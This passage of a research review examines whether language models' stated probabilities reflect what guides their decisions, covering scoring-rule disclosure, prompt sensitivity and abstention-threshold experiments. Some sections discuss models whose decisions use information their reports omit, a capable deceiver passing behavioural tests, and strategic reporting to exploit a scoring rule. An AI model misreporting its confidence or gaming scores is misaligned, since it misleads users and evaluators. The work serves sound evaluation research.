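Herrmann and Levinstein proposed four standards for deciding whether something inside a model deserves to be called a belief. They had in mind patterns in the model's internal activity, which researchers read with a separate program called a probe:

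- **Accuracy.** The beliefs should be mostly right on subjects where the model ought to know the answer. If they are degrees of belief, they should score well under a strictly proper rule.
- **Coherence.** They should roughly obey the laws of probability and stay the same when a sentence is rephrased.
- **Uniformity.** The same method of reading them should work across subjects, for cities as well as for numbers.
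- **Use.** The model should rely on them when it decides what to write.

All four are matters of degree, and Herrmann and Levinstein argue that none is enough alone. In earlier work, they examined a probe that separated true sentences from false ones with more than 80% accuracy on a set of common facts. When they added negated sentences, such as "Paris is not the capital of France", its accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%. The probe had detected something that correlated with truth in the original sentences but was not truth.

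The standards can also be applied to the percentages a model writes, although Herrmann and Levinstein didn't design them for this. Calibration and the Brier score test accuracy. A model that gives 70% to a claim and 50% to its negation is incoherent. But a model could state accurate, coherent percentages and still make its decisions on some other basis, in which case the percentages would fail the standard of use. An overconfident model, on the other hand, may sincerely act on the inflated percentages it reports. Calibration alone therefore doesn't show whether a model believes the percentages it states.

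Herrmann and Levinstein recommended looking inside models because they thought behaviour offered little evidence. The models of 2024 made no long-term plans and had few ways of affecting the world. Developers have since deployed models as agents that make long series of decisions, so behaviour now offers more evidence. Researchers can also test whether a model uses a supposed belief by altering it inside the model and checking whether the output changes as it should. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) argues that models pass a test of this general kind. Outside evaluators can't alter the internals of a closed model, so they have to compare what it says with what it does.

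### An instruction is not an incentive

An economist who pays participants by the Brier score gives them a reason to tell the truth. As Herrmann and Levinstein point out, an experimenter can tell a model that it will be paid this way, but the model can't receive the money, and it's unclear whether it would care about money if it could. In an ordinary evaluation, the score has no consequences for the model. The rule is text in the prompt, which the model may or may not act on.

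This weakens several of the arguments against disclosure. Risk aversion and side bets give people reasons to misreport, but those reasons don't apply to a model with no payment and no bet. The theorem that truthful reporting is the best choice doesn't apply to such a model either, because it assumes a reporter who wants a good expected score.

A model could still report strategically if it treats the scoring rule as part of its task. If the prompt tells it to "maximize your score", a model trained to follow instructions may report whichever probability it expects to score best. Under a strictly proper rule, that probability is the model's belief, but under absolute error it is 0% or 100%.

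Training can make such behaviour more likely because rewarding good scores changes the model itself. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) reports that models trained with five different strictly proper rules became different forecasters. Training on the Brier score gave the best Brier score and discrimination, while training on the logarithmic score gave the lowest calibration error. A model that was rewarded in training when it pursued whatever score its prompt described might keep pursuing stated scores in a test, where they have no consequences.

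A model might also imitate people. Its training text includes forecasters who hedge, gamblers who spread their bets and students who worry about marks. A mention of scoring could prompt it to write like them and move its stated probability towards 50%, even without their incentive to do so.

Experiments can help separate these possibilities, which predict different responses to different scoring rules. A capable model that seeks a high score would not change its reported probabilities when the prompt announces squared error, but would move them toward 0 or 1 when it announces absolute error. A model that reacts only to being told it is graded would change its reports by a similar amount under both rules, and a model that ignores the announcement would not change them under either.

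### Comparing reports with decisions

*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models' decisions fit the probabilities they state. Its four medical tasks covered structural heart disease, diabetes, fever in children and colic in crying infants. The heart cases came from hospital records and the diabetes cases from a US health survey. For the two children's tasks, a paediatric specialist had built statistical models that link symptoms to conditions. The study tested GPT-5 at minimal and high reasoning effort, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout, all released in 2025.

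For each task, Yamin and colleagues ran 200 cases five times each. One prompt described a patient and asked for the probability of the condition. Another, in a separate conversation, gave the same description and asked whether the model could make a decision and what it would decide if it had to. The researchers combined these two answers into one of three actions: diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer. Using separate conversations kept the stated probability from influencing the decision.

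The experimenters asked whether any near-rational decision-maker could sincerely hold the stated probabilities and act as the model did. They did not assume how much weight each model gave to a missed diagnosis or a false alarm. They called a decision-maker near-rational if it tends to choose the action with the higher expected value but sometimes chooses otherwise. Such a decision-maker must pass two tests.

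One test is whether knowing a model's decision helps predict the patient's condition when its stated probability is already known. Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 60% chance of having a disease, then diagnoses it in 50 of them and rules it out in the other 50. If 70% of the diagnosed patients have the disease and only 50% of the others do, the model's decisions used information that its stated probabilities left out. Yamin and colleagues describe such a model as knowing more than it says.

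They measured the extra information with a statistic called conditional mutual information, which is zero if the action adds nothing:

| Model | Heart disease | Infant crying | Fever | Diabetes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 0.08 | 0.19 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 0.15 | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.02 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.07 | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.04 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.07 | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.27 |

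All 16 results were significantly above zero, so none of the models' stated probabilities included all the information that informed their decisions. An earlier version of the paper measured how much better a model's action could be predicted from its stated probability and the patient's true condition than from the stated probability alone. The improvement ranged from zero to 23%. For GPT-5 with high reasoning, it was 12% on infant crying and under 5% on the other tasks.

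The two measures sometimes give different results. Llama's result on infant crying is the worst in the table, but knowing the true condition improved predictions of its actions by less than 1%, which was not statistically significant. Four of the 16 combinations showed no significant improvement on this measure. The evidence that stated probabilities are incomplete is therefore stronger than the evidence for any ranking of the models.

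A model could also fail this test even if its stated probability is its belief. It might think a missed diagnosis is worse in an older patient, and so act differently at the same stated probability. To allow for such differences, Yamin and colleagues repeated the prediction with the full patient description included. The improvements were mostly smaller, but 12 of the 16 remained significant.

The other test is whether the model becomes more likely to diagnose the condition, and less likely to rule it out, as its stated probability rises. The experimenters sorted the stated probabilities into bands and counted the comparisons in which the odds moved significantly the wrong way. GPT-5 with high reasoning had no violations on any task. When the choice was between diagnosing the condition and ruling it out, the only violations came from Llama on diabetes, where half the comparisons went the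 wrong way.

GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, DeepSeek and Llama also had violations that involved deferring. DeepSeek, for example, moved the wrong way between deferring and ruling out fever in 30% of comparisons. These violations are weaker evidence against the reports because deferring sits between the two diagnoses. The current version of the paper explains that, with three actions to choose from, even a near-rational decision-maker doesn't have to move in order between every pair, so it replaces the pairwise comparisons with a condition on all three actions together.

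Yamin and colleagues also checked whether the models' reports were coherent. If a model estimates that half of a group of patients are men, and gives a probability of 40% for men and 20% for women, it should give 30% when it isn't told the patient's sex. The models' reports departed from this rule by substantially more than those of a simple statistical program trained on the true probabilities. The models whose decisions best fitted their reports were not consistently the most coherent, so a model can do better on Herrmann and Levinstein's standard of use than on their standard of coherence.

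The tests can show that a model doesn't base its decisions on its stated probabilities, but they can't prove that it does. A capable deceiver could pass by choosing actions that fit its false reports. Yamin and colleagues proved that no test using only reports, decisions and outcomes can do better, because a model that passes both tests behaves exactly like some near-rational decision-maker who sincerely holds the stated beliefs.

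A model could pass these tests without planning a deception. Suppose it always reports a number halfway between its belief and 50%, so that 90% becomes 70% and 20% becomes 35%. Each report still corresponds to exactly one belief, so the model's actions add no information to its reports, and the actions still follow the reports in the right order. The tests would therefore miss a uniform shift towards 50%, the distortion economists worried about most. An evaluator could look for this shift by stating the payoffs and checking at which reported probability the model switches actions, but only if the model applies those payoffs correctly.

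### Announcing squared error

Yamin and colleagues also ran the probability question with a notice that announced the scoring rule. It explained the Brier score, under the name of mean squared error, and asked for the model's "best probability estimate". The earlier version of the paper included a matching notice for absolute error. The table gives the typical difference (root mean square) between reports with and without each notice, averaged over the four tasks. It also gives the spread (standard deviation) when a model answered the ordinary prompt repeatedly:

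| Model | Spread between repeats | Change with squared error | Change with absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 0.089 | 0.070 | 0.063 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 0.110 | 0.108 | 0.107 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.091 | 0.095 | 0.096 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.097 | 0.218 | 0.217 |

Some of this change is due to chance. Two independent draws with the same spread typically differ by about 1.4 times that spread, even if nothing has shifted. Llama's spread is 0.097, so by this rough calculation, which is not in the paper, chance alone would produce a difference of about 0.14, well short of the actual 0.218. The other models changed by less than the 0.13 to 0.16 that the same calculation predicts for them.

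That shortfall probably reflects the use of averages. The earlier version describes comparing averages of five repetitions, which vary less than single draws, so chance would produce differences of only 0.06 to 0.07. By that calculation, the other models may have shifted slightly too, but Llama is the only one that clearly shifted on either calculation.

Telling models they will be scored by absolute error gives a more direct test of strategic reporting, because that rule rewards moving every report to the nearer extreme. If a model's beliefs were spread evenly between 0 and 1, doing this would change its reports by about 0.29. GPT-5 with high reasoning changed its reports by 0.063, slightly less than under squared error. Neither GPT-5 nor DeepSeek showed signs of exploiting the rule's reward for false certainty. Asking for a best estimate may have helped, since it specified what to report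 regardless of what the rule rewarded.

Llama's reports changed by almost the same amount under both notices, although one rule rewards reporting its actual belief and the other rewards an extreme report. The simplest explanation is that it reacted to the notice and not to the formula. But the figures give only the size of the change, so the two notices could have moved its reports in different directions.

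For the same reason, the comparison doesn't show whether announcing squared error made reports more accurate. Llama's reports could have moved 22 points towards the true probabilities or away from them. The experimenters also didn't report whether the notice brought stated probabilities closer to the ones that guide decisions, which would be the most useful thing to know about disclosure.

### Other prompts that name a score

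In *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025) scored models' stated probabilities against outcomes. They gave four models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 3.1 405B) 100 questions about events in December 2024, after the models' training data ended. One of their 37 experimental prompts added a sentence explaining that the forecast would receive a Brier score, "the mean squared difference between the forecast and the actual outcome".

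The sentence made almost no difference. The average Brier score worsened by 0.006, which was not statistically significant, and the average forecast was 45.3% with or without it. Forecasts were an average of 14.8 percentage points from 50% with the sentence and 13.4 without it. The reported statistics imply that the true effect on the Brier score was probably between an improvement of 0.005 and a worsening of 0.017. For comparison, the models' average scores were between 0.21 and 0.23. The experiment could detect larger effects, since an instruction to use Bayesian reasoning worsened scores by a statistically significant 0.030.

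Prompts with imaginary stakes also failed to help. One called "Tipping" worsened the average score by 0.006, and one that described the forecast as extremely important to the person asking worsened it by 0.004, though neither effect was significant. These models are now two years old and wrote fairly short replies, so the result may not hold for models that reason at length about what the person prompting them wants.

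Fang and colleagues went further by having each model play 50 rounds of a quiz about common misconceptions, scored with a version of the logarithmic rule. On a question with four options, a model that stated 90% confidence gained 55 points if it was right and lost 87 if it was wrong. At 99%, it gained 60 or lost 187. They then placed a record of the game before each new test question. The record listed every answer, confidence level and score, and labelled the model overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated.

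The record alone reduced the average calibration error from 0.311 to 0.279, and all four models improved. Discrimination, measured by AUROC, rose for Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-27B but fell for the two models that started with the best scores, from 0.720 to 0.684 for o3-mini and from 0.721 to 0.692 for gpt-oss-20B. The full method added an instruction to think step by step and reached a calibration error of 0.130, but step-by-step thinking without the game reached 0.166.

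This experiment can't isolate the effect of naming a rule, because a model told it has been overconfident can lower its percentages without considering the points. Fang and colleagues also tried a symmetric rule, under which a right answer gains as many points as a wrong one loses at the same confidence, and found that their results held. That rule isn't strictly proper, although they describe it that way. A model with a 60% chance of being right gains more points on average the more confidence it states, so it does best by stating the highest confidence allowed. If a rule that rewards exaggeration works about as well as one that rewards honest reporting, the models were probably learning from the feedback rather than the incentive.

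In *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy*, Todasco (2025) replaced the percentage with bets in an invented currency. Grok 4, Mistral Large 2 and Qwen 3 Max predicted whether six other models would answer mathematics and logic questions correctly. In one condition, the three models only made predictions. In the other, they started with 1,000,000 coins, staked between 1 and 100,000 on each prediction at even odds, and were told to finish with as many coins as possible. Their predictions were 81.5% accurate with bets and 79.1% without, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.089).

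The stakes did carry information about confidence. Predictions with stakes of up to 1,000 coins were right 74% of the time, compared with 99% for stakes of 40,000 or more. But an even-odds bet is not a strictly proper scoring rule. Each round had 150 predictions, and ten maximum stakes would use up the starting balance. A model that cared only about its expected balance would therefore put nearly everything on its ten safest predictions and one coin on each of the others.

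The models spread their coins far more widely, and only 170 of the 5,400 stakes reached 40,000. Todasco compares Qwen to a disciplined gambler who sizes each bet according to the advantage. Betting this way is sensible for someone who could be ruined, and the models may have responded to the prompt's warning about bankruptcy or imitated careful gamblers. In either case, a larger stake indicates more confidence, but an evaluator can't convert it into a probability without knowing how the model sized its bets.

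## How far wording alone moves stated confidence

Adding a sentence about the Brier score to a prompt gives the model information about scoring, but it also lengthens the prompt, suggests that someone is checking, and puts technical words or numbers before the question. Any of these could change the percentage a model states. If a model states 88% on average without the sentence and 84% with it, the scoring rule may not have caused the difference. Llama 4 Scout's stated confidence moved by almost the same amount under two different rules, which also suggests that something other than the rule may have caused the change.

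Drug trials address this problem by giving the comparison group a placebo. The equivalent here is a control text of similar length, position and tone that contains no information about scoring. If the control text lowers average stated confidence from 88% to 85%, the rule can account for only the remaining one-point drop to 84%.

One control text may not be enough. A sentence about the weather can match the scoring note's length but doesn't suggest an assessment. A sentence saying that an expert will read the reply does, but it may also act as a hint about how to respond, which makes it a weak form of disclosure. An evaluator who tries both can estimate the separate effects of the extra text, the prospect of assessment and the rule on stated confidence.

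### Adding text that has nothing to do with the question

*When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* includes something close to a control text. The experimenters tested three open models, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters, on eight classification tasks and asked for a confidence score from 0 to 10. Before each task they placed a short remark that criticized the model, praised it or was irrelevant, such as one about discussing philosophy with a toaster. They used three versions of each kind of remark and averaged the results. The table also includes the instruction, mentioned earlier, to base stated confidence on internal probabilities.

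| Added text | Average stated confidence (0–10) | Correlation with the model's internal probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.43 | 0.27 |
| Criticism | 8.61 | 0.15 |
| Approval | 8.81 | 0.13 |
| Irrelevant remark | 8.65 | 0.18 |
| Instruction to reflect internal probabilities | 8.40 | 0.22 |

All three kinds of remark raised stated confidence and weakened its match with the probability the model gave to its chosen option. These changes were statistically significant, but the changes under the instruction were not.

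Criticism raised the models' stated confidence, but irrelevant remarks raised it slightly more, so the criticism itself may have added nothing. Approval raised the confidence score by 0.38 and irrelevant remarks raised it by 0.23, which leaves about 0.15 for the approval itself. That difference is uncertain because the experimenters compared each kind of remark only with no remark, not with the other kinds.

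The correlations show how well stated confidence follows an internal measure, not how well it separates right answers from wrong ones. A weaker correlation may be a sign that stated confidence has become worse at separating them, but it doesn't prove this.

Numbers in the prompt can also affect the reply. On three of the tasks, the experimenters varied the confidence scores in the worked examples. When an example had a very high score, the models mostly replied with scores from 8 to 10. When two examples had the same score, the replies varied less. A scoring note that works out the payoffs for reports of 70% and 90% also contains confidence numbers, and the model might give answers close to those numbers without using the payoffs at all. A fair control for that note would need to include the same numbers for a purpose other than explaining payoffs.

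### Changing the question

Researchers have known for years that the way they ask a model for its confidence matters. In 2023, Katherine Tian and colleagues reported that the percentages chat models wrote out were better calibrated than probabilities estimated from repeated sampling. The same year, Miao Xiong and colleagues compared several ways of asking and found that agreement among sampled answers was more reliable than stated confidence. The models in both studies are long out of date, but experimenters still use Tian's prompt.

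Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, measured how much the wording matters. They tested 11 models on four sets of factual questions, mostly with open models of 7 to 123 billion parameters. The models first answered a question and then, in reply to a second prompt, stated their confidence. In one experiment, the researchers used ten versions of the request for an answer, such as "Answer the question with minimal words". In another, they kept that request fixed and used seven versions of the confidence question:

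- Three asked for the probability of being correct on different scales: 0 to 1, 0% to 100%, and 0 to 10.
- Two replaced "probability" with "confidence" or "certainty".
- Two asked for one of 13 phrases, from "Almost No Chance" to "Almost Certain", either as a plain list or as lettered options.

Xia and colleagues converted every reply to a scale from 0 to 1 and measured the spread (standard deviation) of a model's confidence across the prompts. The spread was about 1.4 percentage points when only the request for an answer changed and 8.7 when the confidence question changed, roughly six times as large. (The paper reports these results as robustness, which is 1 minus the spread, with scores of 0.986 and 0.913.) The researchers suggest that changing the request for an answer mostly left the answers the same, so the prompts were nearly identical by the time the models stated their confidence.

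Some of the 8.7-point spread comes from converting phrases to percentages. The highest phrase, "Almost Certain", counts as 95%, so a model that gave 100% on every numerical scale and chose the top phrase both times would show a spread of about 2 points. The "certainty" question, as printed, also asks for a number from 0 to 10, so it changes both the wording and the scale. Numerical answers agreed more closely with one another than with the phrases, and models of up to 32 billion parameters had particular trouble with the lettered options. For a scoring note that leaves the form of the question unchanged, the relevant comparison is probably a spread smaller than 8.7 points.

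Some individual cases are also more extreme than the averages. Mistral's 123-billion-parameter model gave equivalent answers to a question about titanium under all ten wordings of the request, but its stated confidence was 100% for five of them and 0% for the other five.

A model that always states 90% confidence would get a perfect robustness score of 1, so high robustness alone doesn't show that stated confidence is accurate. On PopQA, a set of questions that includes many about obscure people and places, stated confidence had a robustness of 0.98 but a calibration error of 0.61. It also hardly changed when a model gave answers with different meanings to the same question. Stated confidence may therefore be stable under rewording partly because it changes little in general.

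In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) looked inside two models with 3 billion parameters for the effects of wording. They searched for the components that push stated confidence up after a wrong answer. They measured the model's internal preference for high confidence numbers over low ones just before it writes a number, and recorded how far this preference fell when they replaced the model's wrong answer with the right one.

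For one of the models, Qwen2.5-3B, they repeated the search with three rewordings of the confidence question. Between six and eight of the ten most important components stayed the same, but the size of the fall varied threefold. The fall was 7.07 under the original wording, 10.63 under "How certain are you that it is correct?" and 3.35 under "How likely is it that your answer is accurate?" Wording seems to change how strongly a largely shared mechanism acts. However, the test covered only one model and one set of questions, and the internal score doesn't convert directly into percentage points. Another check in the paper gives a fall of 8.50 for what appears to be the original condition, so some of the variation may have come from the choice of questions.

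### The internal measure moves too

An evaluator might hope to avoid these problems by comparing stated confidence with token confidence, the probability of the answer's words. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* shows that this measure also depends on the prompt. The experimenters tested five open models on four sets of questions, which makes 20 combinations. For each question they fixed the answer, its stated confidence and the verdict on whether it was correct. They then changed only the text in front of the answer and read the token confidence again:

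| Text before the answer | Average token confidence | AUROC of token confidence |
|---|---|---|
| The question, followed by "Answer:" | 0.15 | 0.57 |
| The same, with "Answer:" moved to the start of the model's reply | 0.19 | 0.55 |
| A request for a short guess and nothing else | 0.56 | 0.72 |
| A request for a guess and its probability | 0.73 | 0.76 |

The AUROC of stated confidence was 0.70 throughout, because the stated percentages never changed. Stated confidence therefore looks like the better guide to correctness in the first two rows, and token confidence in the last two. Between the first row and the last, the better measure changed in 8 of the 20 combinations, counting only changes that were unlikely to be due to chance. Most of the improvement in the AUROC of token confidence came from the request for a short guess, which mentions neither confidence nor scoring.

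This complicates a natural test of disclosure. Suppose a scoring note brings stated confidence closer to token confidence, and the evaluator measures both under the prompt that contains the note. The stated percentages may have become more faithful, or the token probabilities may have moved towards them. Measuring token confidence under one fixed prompt removes that ambiguity, but the result then depends on the prompt the evaluator picked. The paper concludes that no context is a neutral baseline for token confidence, and recommends choosing a context that suits the purpose of the score.

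The wording of an answer also affects how much confidence a model states in it. TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, lists several accepted forms of each answer. The experimenters gave models two correct forms and asked how likely each was to be right. The models gave the standard form 11 points more confidence than the first alternative listed. Across all four sets of questions, they gave a correct answer only 6 points more than a plausible wrong one. A scoring note could therefore change stated confidence indirectly, by leading a model to phrase its answers differently.

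### Whether a prompt can make stated uncertainty more faithful

A one-line instruction to report internal probabilities failed, but Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *MetaFaith*, had more success with longer prompts that tell a model to reflect on how sure it is and to express that in its answer. They measured whether the firmness of the model's wording, rather than a stated percentage, matched its internal uncertainty, which they estimated from the consistency of its answers.

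A judge model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, divided each reply into claims and rated how decisively the reply stated each one, from 0 to 1. It then checked each claim against 20 more replies to the same question. If 12 of them supported the claim and 8 contradicted it, the tested model's internal confidence was 0.6. If the claim's decisiveness was rated 0.9, the wording was 0.3 too firm.

Across 16 models and 10 sets of questions, ordinary requests to express uncertainty brought only marginal gains. The reflective prompts improved the match by up to 61%, and human judges preferred the resulting replies to those from a simple request 83% of the time. So a prompt can do more than make a model sound uniformly more or less sure. These prompts contained no scoring rule, so they are a demanding comparison for telling models the rule. If a scoring note improves a model's reports, it may do so by prompting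 the model to reflect, and a request to reflect might work as well or better.

The result also depends on the internal measure used. Liu and colleagues chose consistency after other measures matched the firmness of the wording poorly in preliminary tests. But a model can be consistently wrong, in which case faithful wording would be firm and misleading. Liu and colleagues also found that existing methods for matching confidence to correctness could make wording less faithful to the model's own uncertainty. A prompt that improves one match may therefore not improve the other.

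### Why leaving out the scoring rule isn't neutral

Because stated confidence is sensitive to wording, results from any single prompt that discloses the scoring rule are suspect. An evaluator who tries one sentence about the Brier score and sees confidence fall by four points has measured only the effect of that sentence. Another accurate description of the same rule might lower confidence by one point or raise it by two.

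No prompt wording is sure to leave a model's stated confidence unaffected. Even a prompt that omits the scoring rule has to ask about "probability", "confidence" or "certainty", offer some scale and specify some format, and all of these choices can affect the reply. Omitting the rule removes only one possible influence, so an opponent of disclosure can't assume that the prompt without it elicits the model's real confidence and that adding the rule distorts it.

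The earlier argument about realistic use is a better defence of leaving the scoring rule out of the prompt, but it is about whether such a prompt is relevant, not whether it is neutral. Ordinary users also rarely ask for only a number between 0.0 and 1.0.

Averaging over many wordings makes the result depend less on any one of them, but it still depends on which wordings the evaluator includes. A set made up mostly of verbal phrases could give a different average from a set made up mostly of percentages. To test whether disclosing the scoring rule changes stated confidence, an evaluator therefore needs several versions of the prompt with the rule and several without it. If average confidence ranges from 80% to 86% across the versions with the rule and from 82% to 89% across those without it, disclosure may have had no effect.

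### What would show that disclosure helped

A change in average confidence is the easiest effect to produce and the weakest evidence that a model has become better at judging its answers. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 60 right. It states 95% confidence on 50 answers, of which 40 are right, and 85% on the other 50, of which 20 are right. Adding one note to the prompt makes the model subtract 30 points from every percentage. Adding a different note leaves the two percentages unchanged but helps the model sort its answers between them, so that 48 of the 50 answers at 95% are right and only 12 of the 50 at 85%.

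| Prompt | Average confidence | Calibration error | AUROC | Brier score | Brier score after recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No note | 90% | 0.30 | 0.71 | 0.31 | 0.20 |
| Note that lowers every percentage | 60% | 0.15 | 0.71 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Note that improves the sorting | 90% | 0.31 | 0.88 | 0.30 | 0.11 |

The note that improves the sorting looks useless when judged by calibration error and barely helpful when judged by the Brier score. The last column shows the score after the evaluator replaces each stated percentage with the share of answers at that percentage that were right. After this correction, the first note makes no difference, while the second nearly halves the score.

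In a real test, the evaluator would fit the correction on one set of questions and apply it to another. Zhao and colleagues did this with Platt scaling, a standard method that fits a smooth curve from stated confidence to accuracy. On PopQA, it cut the calibration error of Llama-3.2-3B from 0.568 to 0.008. As long as the curve slopes upwards, the order of the answers doesn't change, so AUROC stays the same. An evaluator can therefore correct a model's average confidence without telling the model anything.

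A higher AUROC is stronger evidence that disclosure helped, but the gain has to exceed the gain from control texts. A prompt can encourage a model to use more of the scale without mentioning scoring, and this may reveal differences in confidence that the model had previously rounded away. The answers should also stay the same in both conditions, because if disclosure changes them, AUROC can rise because the model's mistakes have become easier to spot.

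Better calibration still matters to people who read the percentages directly and have no curve for correcting them. The evidence for disclosure would be stronger if confidence moved in the right direction on different types of questions. A warning about mistakes would tend to lower every percentage, while a strictly proper rule also gives a model a reason to raise its report from 70% on easy questions that it gets right 90% of the time.

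## Whether models follow a stated error penalty

Stating the error penalty saves a model from having to guess it, but the model still has to use it. A model that ignores the note answers or abstains out of habit, and its score reflects that habit just as it would under a closed rubric. Moon tested whether open models use the rule. In Moon's terms, a model is threshold-compliant if it answers exactly when its own probability of being correct is above t. Compliance raises a model's score only under three conditions:

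- Abstaining is an available reply.
- The model applies the threshold to a probability of being correct.
- The model has a usable estimate of that probability, and uses it.

A poor total score doesn't show which condition has failed. As *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) explains, a model scores above zero, the score for always abstaining, only if its accuracy on the questions it answers is above t. Suppose a model answers 40 of 100 questions at t = 0.75 and gets 24 right. With the matching penalty of 3 points per wrong answer, it scores 24 − 3 × 16 = −24. It may have believed that all 40 answers were at least 75% likely to be right, or it may have rated many of them lower and answered anyway.

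Moon couldn't observe the models' beliefs, but could check two conditions that must hold if a model complies and its beliefs don't change with the threshold t. Raising t should never increase the number of answers, and a model that declines a question at one threshold should not answer it at a higher one. Passing both checks doesn't prove compliance, because a model that always abstains passes them without complying.

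### How much the threshold changed abstention

Moon's main set was 12 checkpoints, or saved versions, of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters (OLMo 3, OLMo 2, Tulu 3 and SmolLM3). Each model had one checkpoint saved after training on example replies, one saved after training on preferences between replies, and its released version. Moon gave them 1,000 short factual questions, each followed by Kalai and colleagues' note. At t = 0.75, all 12 scored below zero, averaging −0.23 to −1.08 points per question. The OLMo 3 checkpoints abstained on 48% to 70% of questions, while the Tulu 3 checkpoints abstained on 5% or 6%.

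Moon ran 500 of the questions again with an extra line: "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'." The table shows the percentage of questions on which models abstained, including some larger models that Moon tested in less detail:

| Models | No rule | t = 0.5 | t = 0.75 | t = 0.9 | Line, no rule | Line, t = 0.5 | Line, t = 0.75 | Line, t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the 12 checkpoints | 4 | 24 | 20 | 19 | 54 | 93 | 91 | 92 |
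| Qwen2.5-7B | 10 | 53 | 54 | 59 | 53 | 88 | 89 | 92 |
| Qwen3-14B | 7 | 19 | 17 | 19 | 42 | 63 | 66 | 66 |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 6 | 17 | 16 | 14 | 18 | 38 | 40 | 41 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 9 | 66 | 67 | 66 | 57 | 79 | 80 | 80 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 6 | 40 | 36 | 37 | 90 | 97 | 98 | 98 |

At a threshold of t = 0.75, the extra line raised average abstention in the 12 checkpoints from 20% to 91%. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points with the line and by 5.5 points without it. Both changes are small and in the wrong direction, since a higher threshold should produce more abstentions.

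With the line, the 12 checkpoints already abstained on 93% of questions at t = 0.5, so their abstention rate had little room to rise. But it didn't rise without the line either. Four other models abstained on 38% to 66% of questions with the line, which left plenty of room for an increase, but their rates rose by at most 3.4 points.

The line both gives the model a way to abstain and limits the form of its reply. Limiting the reply doesn't seem to explain the effect, because asking for an answer of only a few words reduced abstention at t = 0.75 to 9%. Permission to say "I don't know", with no threshold stated, raised abstention to 55%. Moon also stated the 0.75 rule in three other ways. Abstention was 24% when the prompt expressed the rule as point penalties, and 35% and 10% under two paraphrases. Abstention therefore varied more with the wording of a single threshold than with the threshold's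 value.

### Why a high abstention rate isn't compliance

Testing a single threshold can mislead an evaluator about whether models take the penalty seriously. With the extra line, models abstained nine times out of ten at t = 0.75, but the results at other thresholds and the models' decisions on individual questions suggest that they were not responding to the penalty. Without the line, as the threshold rose from 0.5 to 0.99, the checkpoints declined an average of 13.5% of questions at one threshold and then answered them at a stricter one. For the released OLMo 3, the share was 40.1%. These reversals are inconsistent with a fixed belief, although Moon notes that the stated threshold might itself change a model's belief and that noise could add some reversals.

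With the line, at most 7.6% of any checkpoint's questions showed a reversal, but this apparent consistency comes mostly from abstaining on nearly everything. The released OLMo 3's abstentions would comply with the rule only if it estimated that 483 of its 500 answers were each less than 50% likely to be right. Only 32% of those answers were correct, but better estimates would have identified many worth giving. When Moon used the checkpoints' own P(True) readings, corrected against known answers, to decide which questions to answer at t = 0.5, the checkpoints answered 46% of the questions on average, with 71% accuracy.

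A good score isn't proof of compliance either. OLMo 2 32B scored 0.33 points per question at t = 0.75 without the line, well above zero. But it showed no sign of using the threshold, since it abstained on 40% of questions at t = 0.5 and 37% at t = 0.9.

Even counting abstentions is difficult. Without the line, the checkpoints declined to answer in the first sentence of 12.7% of their replies and did so less directly in another 7.7%, according to the language model that graded them. Moon also compared the questions each checkpoint declined with the questions where its P(True) was lowest. On average, the checkpoints gave up about 7 more correct answers per 100 abstentions than if they had declined the questions with the lowest P(True). This gap ranged from 19 more to 29 fewer across checkpoints and changed with the grading method, so it is weak evidence that the models abstained on the wrong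 questions.

### Supplying the probability

A model might ignore the threshold because it has no usable estimate of the probability that its answer is correct. Moon tested this by supplying the estimate. Moon showed the model a question, the model's earlier answer and a statement such as "The probability that the candidate answer is correct is 70%." Moon then gave the rule and asked the model whether to give the answer or abstain. The test used 50 questions, with probabilities from 20% to 95% and thresholds from 0.5 to 0.9.

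At a stated probability of 70%, a model that follows the rule should give the answer when t = 0.5 and withhold it when t = 0.9. At 95%, it should answer at both thresholds. Moon measures responsiveness as the average drop in the chance of answering where the rule calls for a change of action, minus the average drop where it doesn't. A model that follows the rule exactly scores 1, and one that ignores the threshold scores 0. The 12 checkpoints averaged 0.037.

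This number makes some of the models look slightly worse than they were. The released OLMo 3 was equally likely to answer or abstain at a probability of 55% when t = 0.5 and 68% when t = 0.9, where it should have been 90%. It also switched gradually from abstaining to answering, and a switch about that gradual would lower the score to only about 0.22 even if the thresholds were correctly placed. OLMo 2, by contrast, hardly responded even to the stated probability.

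Tulu 3 and SmolLM3 weighted their own assessment of the answer about as heavily as the probability in the prompt, so for them the test doesn't fully remove the problem of estimation. When Moon replaced the question and answer with a mention of an unnamed quiz question, average responsiveness rose to 0.18, and the Tulu 3 checkpoints reached 0.30 to 0.51. These models seem able to use a threshold to some extent, but they do so less when the prompt includes a real question.

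Some larger models did better with the real question. Responsiveness was 0.46 for Qwen3-14B and 0.31 for Phi-4, though Moon tested these models on only 20 questions. For OLMo 2, it rose from 0.01 at 7 billion parameters to 0.25 at 32 billion. But the models didn't show this ability in their ordinary decisions. When Qwen3-14B and Phi-4 had to judge their own answers, with the extra line in the prompt, raising t from 0.5 to 0.9 increased their abstention by only 3.4 and 2.6 points.

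### Solving a question while weighing the stakes

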